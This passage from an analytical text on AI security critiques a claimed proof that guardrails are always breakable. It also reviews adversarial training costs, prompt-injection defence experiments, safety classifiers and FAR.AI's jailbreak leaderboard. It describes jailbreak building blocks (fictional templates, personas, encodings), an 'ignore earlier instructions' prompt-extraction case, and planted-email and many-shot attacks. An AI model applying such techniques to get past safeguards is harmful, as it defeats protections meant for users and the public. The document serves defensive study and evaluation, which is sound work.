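Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the taxonomy of attacks used earlier, argues that this cycle is mathematically unavoidable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. When NIST announced the paper in June 2026, it described the conclusion as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

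The proof uses a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the prompt $x$. The statement to check is

$$K(x) > n$$

for some whole number $n$. The argument then has four steps.

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence.
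2. Only finitely many programs have a length of $n$ bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So $K(x) > n$ must be true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. Then a short program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt that the checker confirms. That program has to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a fixed set of instructions of length $c$.
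4. For large $n$, the total length $c + \log_2 n$ is less than $n$. If $c$ is 1,000 and $n$ is 2,000, for example, the program has about 1,011 bits. It would output a prompt that supposedly no program of 2,000 bits or less can output, which is a contradiction.

So for large enough $n$, the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts. This part of the proof is sound if the checker never confirms anything false. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow, because the statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt. A guardrail has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, which it can do without any information about $K(x)$. Vassilev also defines the prompts in the proof as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so none of them evades it.

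The theorem doesn't imply that every guardrail can be jailbroken. It applies even to a guardrail that refuses every request, since that guardrail also can't confirm that $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, yet no jailbreak can get past it. Such a guardrail is useless, and the difficulty is to block harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The theorem doesn't cover harmless requests, so it can't prove that this is impossible.

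Vassilev's version of the theorem for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length, has a further problem. When short programs can output every blocked prompt, Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't confirm that $K(x) > n$. But $K(x) > n$ is false in that case, so the checker hasn't missed a true statement.

Vassilev also argues informally that a finite set of rules can't keep up with the endless ways of expressing a harmful request. This is more persuasive than the theorem, but infinitely many prompts may not require infinitely many rules, since a single rule that blocks every message containing a certain word covers infinitely many messages. Success depends on whether rules or training can generalise to the disguises that people actually invent, which has to be tested by experiment. The Go programs are better evidence of a lasting problem than the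 theorem is, because people repaired them several times and attackers found another way to win each time.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and building systems that limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. A developer could achieve this even if some prompt always works, because that prompt does no harm if nobody can afford to find it. The proof includes no estimate of that cost and, as Vassilev notes, no method for finding such a prompt.

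## What can be found and removed during training, and at what price?

Before releasing a model, a developer can attack it and train it on the attacks that work. Researchers call this adversarial training. They have studied it most closely in image classifiers, where they can measure both its benefits and its drawbacks.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss low on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered each picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem nested inside another:

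$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the set of permitted perturbations. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures $x$ with correct labels $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss the most with the parameters fixed. In the outer problem, the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

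The training program alternates between the two:

1. It takes a small batch of training pictures.
2. It holds the parameters fixed and alters each picture with projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack described earlier.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures and shifts the parameters to lower that loss.

The program then moves to the next batch and attacks the updated network. If the highest loss that any permitted change could cause were small for every picture, no permitted change could fool the network. But the program finds only the worst change its attack can reach, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

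The linear cat-and-dog classifier from earlier shows what this does to a model. There the inner problem has an exact solution. The lowest score that an attacker can give a picture of a cat is

$$s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Every weight helps the attacker in proportion to its size. Suppose one input value is on average 10 steps out of 255 brighter in cats than in dogs. The average cat is then 5 steps above the midpoint between the two, so an attacker who is allowed to change the value by 8 steps can make it more typical of a dog. Ordinary training still uses this faint clue, but adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Giving up thousands of such clues makes the model less accurate on pictures that nobody has attacked.

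### The computing bill

The attack in step 2 takes a lot of computation because it runs the network repeatedly for every batch. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

A rough count gives about the same figure. An ordinary training step has three parts, each taking about one unit of compute: running the network, passing the gradient back through its layers, and working out the gradient for each parameter. An attack step skips the third part, so ten of them take 20 units. The training step in this recipe takes about 6 units because it uses both the original and the altered picture. That makes 26 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary step.

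Robust networks also need far more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic ones made by image generators. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how much such pictures help in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Under a 40-step attack, accuracy was 56.9% for a network trained only on real pictures and 73.8% for one trained on a mixture with 90% synthetic pictures. Five times as much training helped less, raising their largest network's accuracy under attack from 72.2% to 75.0%.

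Developers can save most of the extra computing that adversarial training requires by training against a one-step attack, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the one it trains on. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists this "catastrophic overfitting" among the four main obstacles to using the method. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its basic fast recipe collapsed in half of all runs. With a safeguard against collapse, all four runs succeeded, and a small network reached about 50.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The only better result in its comparison came from a multi-step method that needed several times as much computing.

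### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a 20-step attack with the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel. By 2023 the record was 71.1% under the tougher AutoAttack tests. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74% in 2024. The highest figure listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 75.28%.

That network has the same basic design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, plus an add-on from *MeanSparse* (2024). The add-on is applied after adversarial training and removes small variations around each internal feature's average value, so an attacker can no longer exploit them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, but by little more than one percentage point.

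So an attacker can still fool the best network on about a quarter of the pictures in this simple benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether more computing would solve this. They trained many networks and fitted a formula to the loss, which for perfect synthetic data is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As the network and the data grow, the first two terms shrink more and more slowly, while $E$ stays the same. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The best network in the paper took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

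In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because some no longer looked like the object named in the label. The last ten points may therefore come from a fault in the test. The forecast assumes 2024 training methods, and a more efficient method could change it.

### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Mądry and colleagues' network design was 95.2% accurate on unaltered pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Papers on robust networks rarely report this loss, so Bunzel estimated its usual size. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The second figure is a better estimate of the loss due to adversarial training itself. Where Bunzel had a result for exactly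 the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points.

The most robust network gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary one. That is nearly 13 times as many mistakes on pictures that nobody has touched. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a share $q$ of all pictures has been attacked, that the ordinary network gets every one of those wrong, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The robust network then makes fewer mistakes overall only if

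$$75.28\,q > 5.9\,(1-q)$$

which means that attackers must have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. Few systems face so many attacks. But mistakes that an attacker chooses usually do more harm than random ones, so a face-recognition lock might justify the loss at a much lower rate, while a program that sorts holiday photos probably never would.

The loss of accuracy is greater on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, robust networks were on average 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones of similar design, and only 32.1% accurate under attack.

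### More attacks, weaker defence

Attacks on language models have no such set $S$, so the developer has to replace the inner maximum with a collection of attacks that have worked. The trained model resists other attacks only to the extent that training on this collection generalizes to them.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of working injections gives a better defence against prompt injection. It ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train an attacking model. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

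The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it when it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark with three new attacks, two of which revised their text over up to about 250 attempts. Under the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of the tasks, and the other copy did so in 27.5%.

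He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a simpler training method in which the model copies recorded safe actions. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column covers a collection made with the team's own attack tool.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | He and colleagues' attacks |
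|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first difference is large. If the two collections were equally good and the results independent, a gap of at least eight tasks would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe known weak spots, and a typical task would probably be safer. The experiment is good evidence that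 more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that more attacks make it worse.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to repetition. An attacking model that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn its reward by using it on every task. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's attacker satisfied its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, and training on thousands of such variants may fix only one weakness.

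The team's own tool, part of a system called PIPETTE, measures variety by strategy. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and a program reduces these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. Another model then scores from 0 to 1 how well the known strategies explain a new injection. The attacker's extra reward is

$$r = \Phi \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $\text{ES}$ is the explanation score. A working injection that the list explains almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.1. One that uses a mostly new strategy, with a score of 0.2, earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't profit from writing original nonsense.

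On Qwen3-4B this tool collected 8,299 injections, more than either of the others, and gave a better defence. A large collection is therefore not a problem in itself. The tools differed in other ways, such as how many attacks they tried at each step, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from variety.

PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns to defend itself. An agent can avoid every injection by stopping work as soon as a document looks suspicious, and a single reward at the end doesn't show it which of its actions were wrong. The copying method, used with RL-Hammer's attacks, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores every token that the agent writes, using the fact that the developer knows where the injection is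 during training:

$$r_{\text{tok}} = \log \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

Training makes tokens with a high score more likely and those with a low score less likely. The agent can then learn which of its steps followed the attacker while still using the rest of the document.

With the full system, adaptive attacks succeeded on 0–10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and attack, compared with up to 92.5% without it. Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks after training, slightly more than the 61.9% it completed before. But the largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, completed only 87.5–90% of users' tasks under attack, down from 97.5%.

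These results are promising, but the attackers were fairly weak. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, using general instructions that were not tailored to how PIPETTE works. The 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong until researchers designed attacks for each one.

### Safety classifiers

A developer can also train a separate safety classifier before release, without changing the model's parameters. Anthropic trains its classifiers on example requests and answers that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Some of the examples are disguised using jailbreak techniques.

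*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the guarded model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded one. But that version blocked too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the team built a more practical one. The 4.4% success rate mentioned earlier is for this second version, tested against a set of automated jailbreaks. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and made the model 23.7% more expensive to run. The 3,000 hours of attacks on the first version are little evidence of how secure the second is, and one participant in a public contest in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak for it.

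*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing power. It reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. A lightweight first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computing power. This took a fortieth of the computing power of one large classifier reading everything. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and the team reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red teaming.

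At 50 million harmless requests a day, the figure used in the earlier illustration, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 190,000 refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% means 25,000. The developer can measure and reduce the refusal rate before launch, when it isn't rushing to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a test of how well the leading models' safeguards withstand known techniques. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* starts from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code collections and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional document with a gap to fill. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for example by adding an invented persona, 17 change the form of the text, for example by encoding it, and 6 are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined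 in more than 100 million ways.

FAR.AI tried 1,500 of these combinations on each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so the team used three rounds. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. This saved a lot of money, and it lost few good attacks because a jailbreak that truly works 75% of the time would pass the first round about 97% of the time.

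| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found |

Based on the average costs, the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These sums cover the use of the models, but not building the toolkit or having experts review the requests. FAR.AI also estimated that an attacker who screens combinations cheaply and stops at the first reliable one would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. The exception was biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for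 any of the four models.

The counts are probably too low. Three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. People checked 600 answers and found that the judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. However, nobody tested whether the harmful instructions were correct.

For the two models that withstood the attack, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using the same method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

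The test also excluded adaptive search, in which the attacker revises an attack after seeing the model's answers. FAR.AI considered it too expensive to run on so many combinations, although it is often the best method against well-defended models. Its exclusion may explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, when the UK AI Security Institute had already found one in April. OpenAI may instead have strengthened the safeguards in between, but a failure to find a jailbreak with fixed attacks isn't enough to establish that.

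### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into what it calls a Minimal Standard. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these fixed attacks can reliably make it help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. A model that passes may still be insecure, but if it fails, its developer has not matched the protection that competitors already provide. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defense: filters that check requests and answers, including those written in common codes; monitors on the model's reasoning and internal signals; and training that stops users from overriding the developer's rules.

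The work needed to meet the standard is harder to estimate than the work needed to test for it. According to the report, the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. Another developer can now copy the published methods, but it would still have to train its own filters and measure how many harmless requests they block.

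Partial progress is possible in much less time. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, which was tested two weeks later. In the other four areas, the attacks produced about as many jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more, so the fix for biology evidently didn't carry over.

### Which flaws could developers have found early?

FAR.AI tested all these models after release, so by the definition used here its jailbreaks are late discoveries if the developers didn't already know about them. Developers could have found almost all of them earlier. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that a quick web search would find some of the building blocks. A developer could have run a similar search for jailbreaks before launch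 for a few thousand dollars in model use.

Many of the 448 combinations share building blocks and probably exploit the same few weaknesses, so they don't represent 448 separate flaws that Grok's developer missed. It is also unclear whether the two companies failed to find these weaknesses or knew about them and released the models anyway. More testing would help only if they failed to find them.

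The result also can't show what share of all late discoveries were avoidable. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks built mostly from known techniques, so it could find only the failures that such attacks expose. The six well-known failures listed earlier are a fairer sample because people found them in many ways. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Failure | What a tester would have needed | Available at release? |
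|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers harmful requests in less common languages | A translation service | Yes |
| Bing Chat reveals its instructions | A request to ignore earlier instructions | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome accepts a forged click | An ordinary review of the extension's code | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks data after an email | A planted email and a gap in each of several filters | Mostly |
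| Claude 2 answers after hundreds of invented examples | The idea of using learning from examples as an attack | Partly |
| ChatGPT repeats a word, then emits training data | The idea for the prompt, and a search of the training data | Doubtful |

Three of the six famous cases needed nothing new, but six cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and any trick looks more obvious once somebody has published it. Translation into Hmong was only one of hundreds of plausible ideas a tester could have tried in early 2023.

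Researchers had described attacks through planted text nine months before Copilot's release, so Microsoft knew what kind of attack to expect and had built filters against it. Finding the specific route past all the filters took skilled work on the complete product. A tester who asked what else a longer input made possible might have thought of the attack with hundreds of examples.

The repeated-word prompt is the hardest case, because nothing about the model indicated that this prompt would behave differently from any other. But unlike the outsiders who found the flaw, OpenAI could have compared the strange output directly with its training data.
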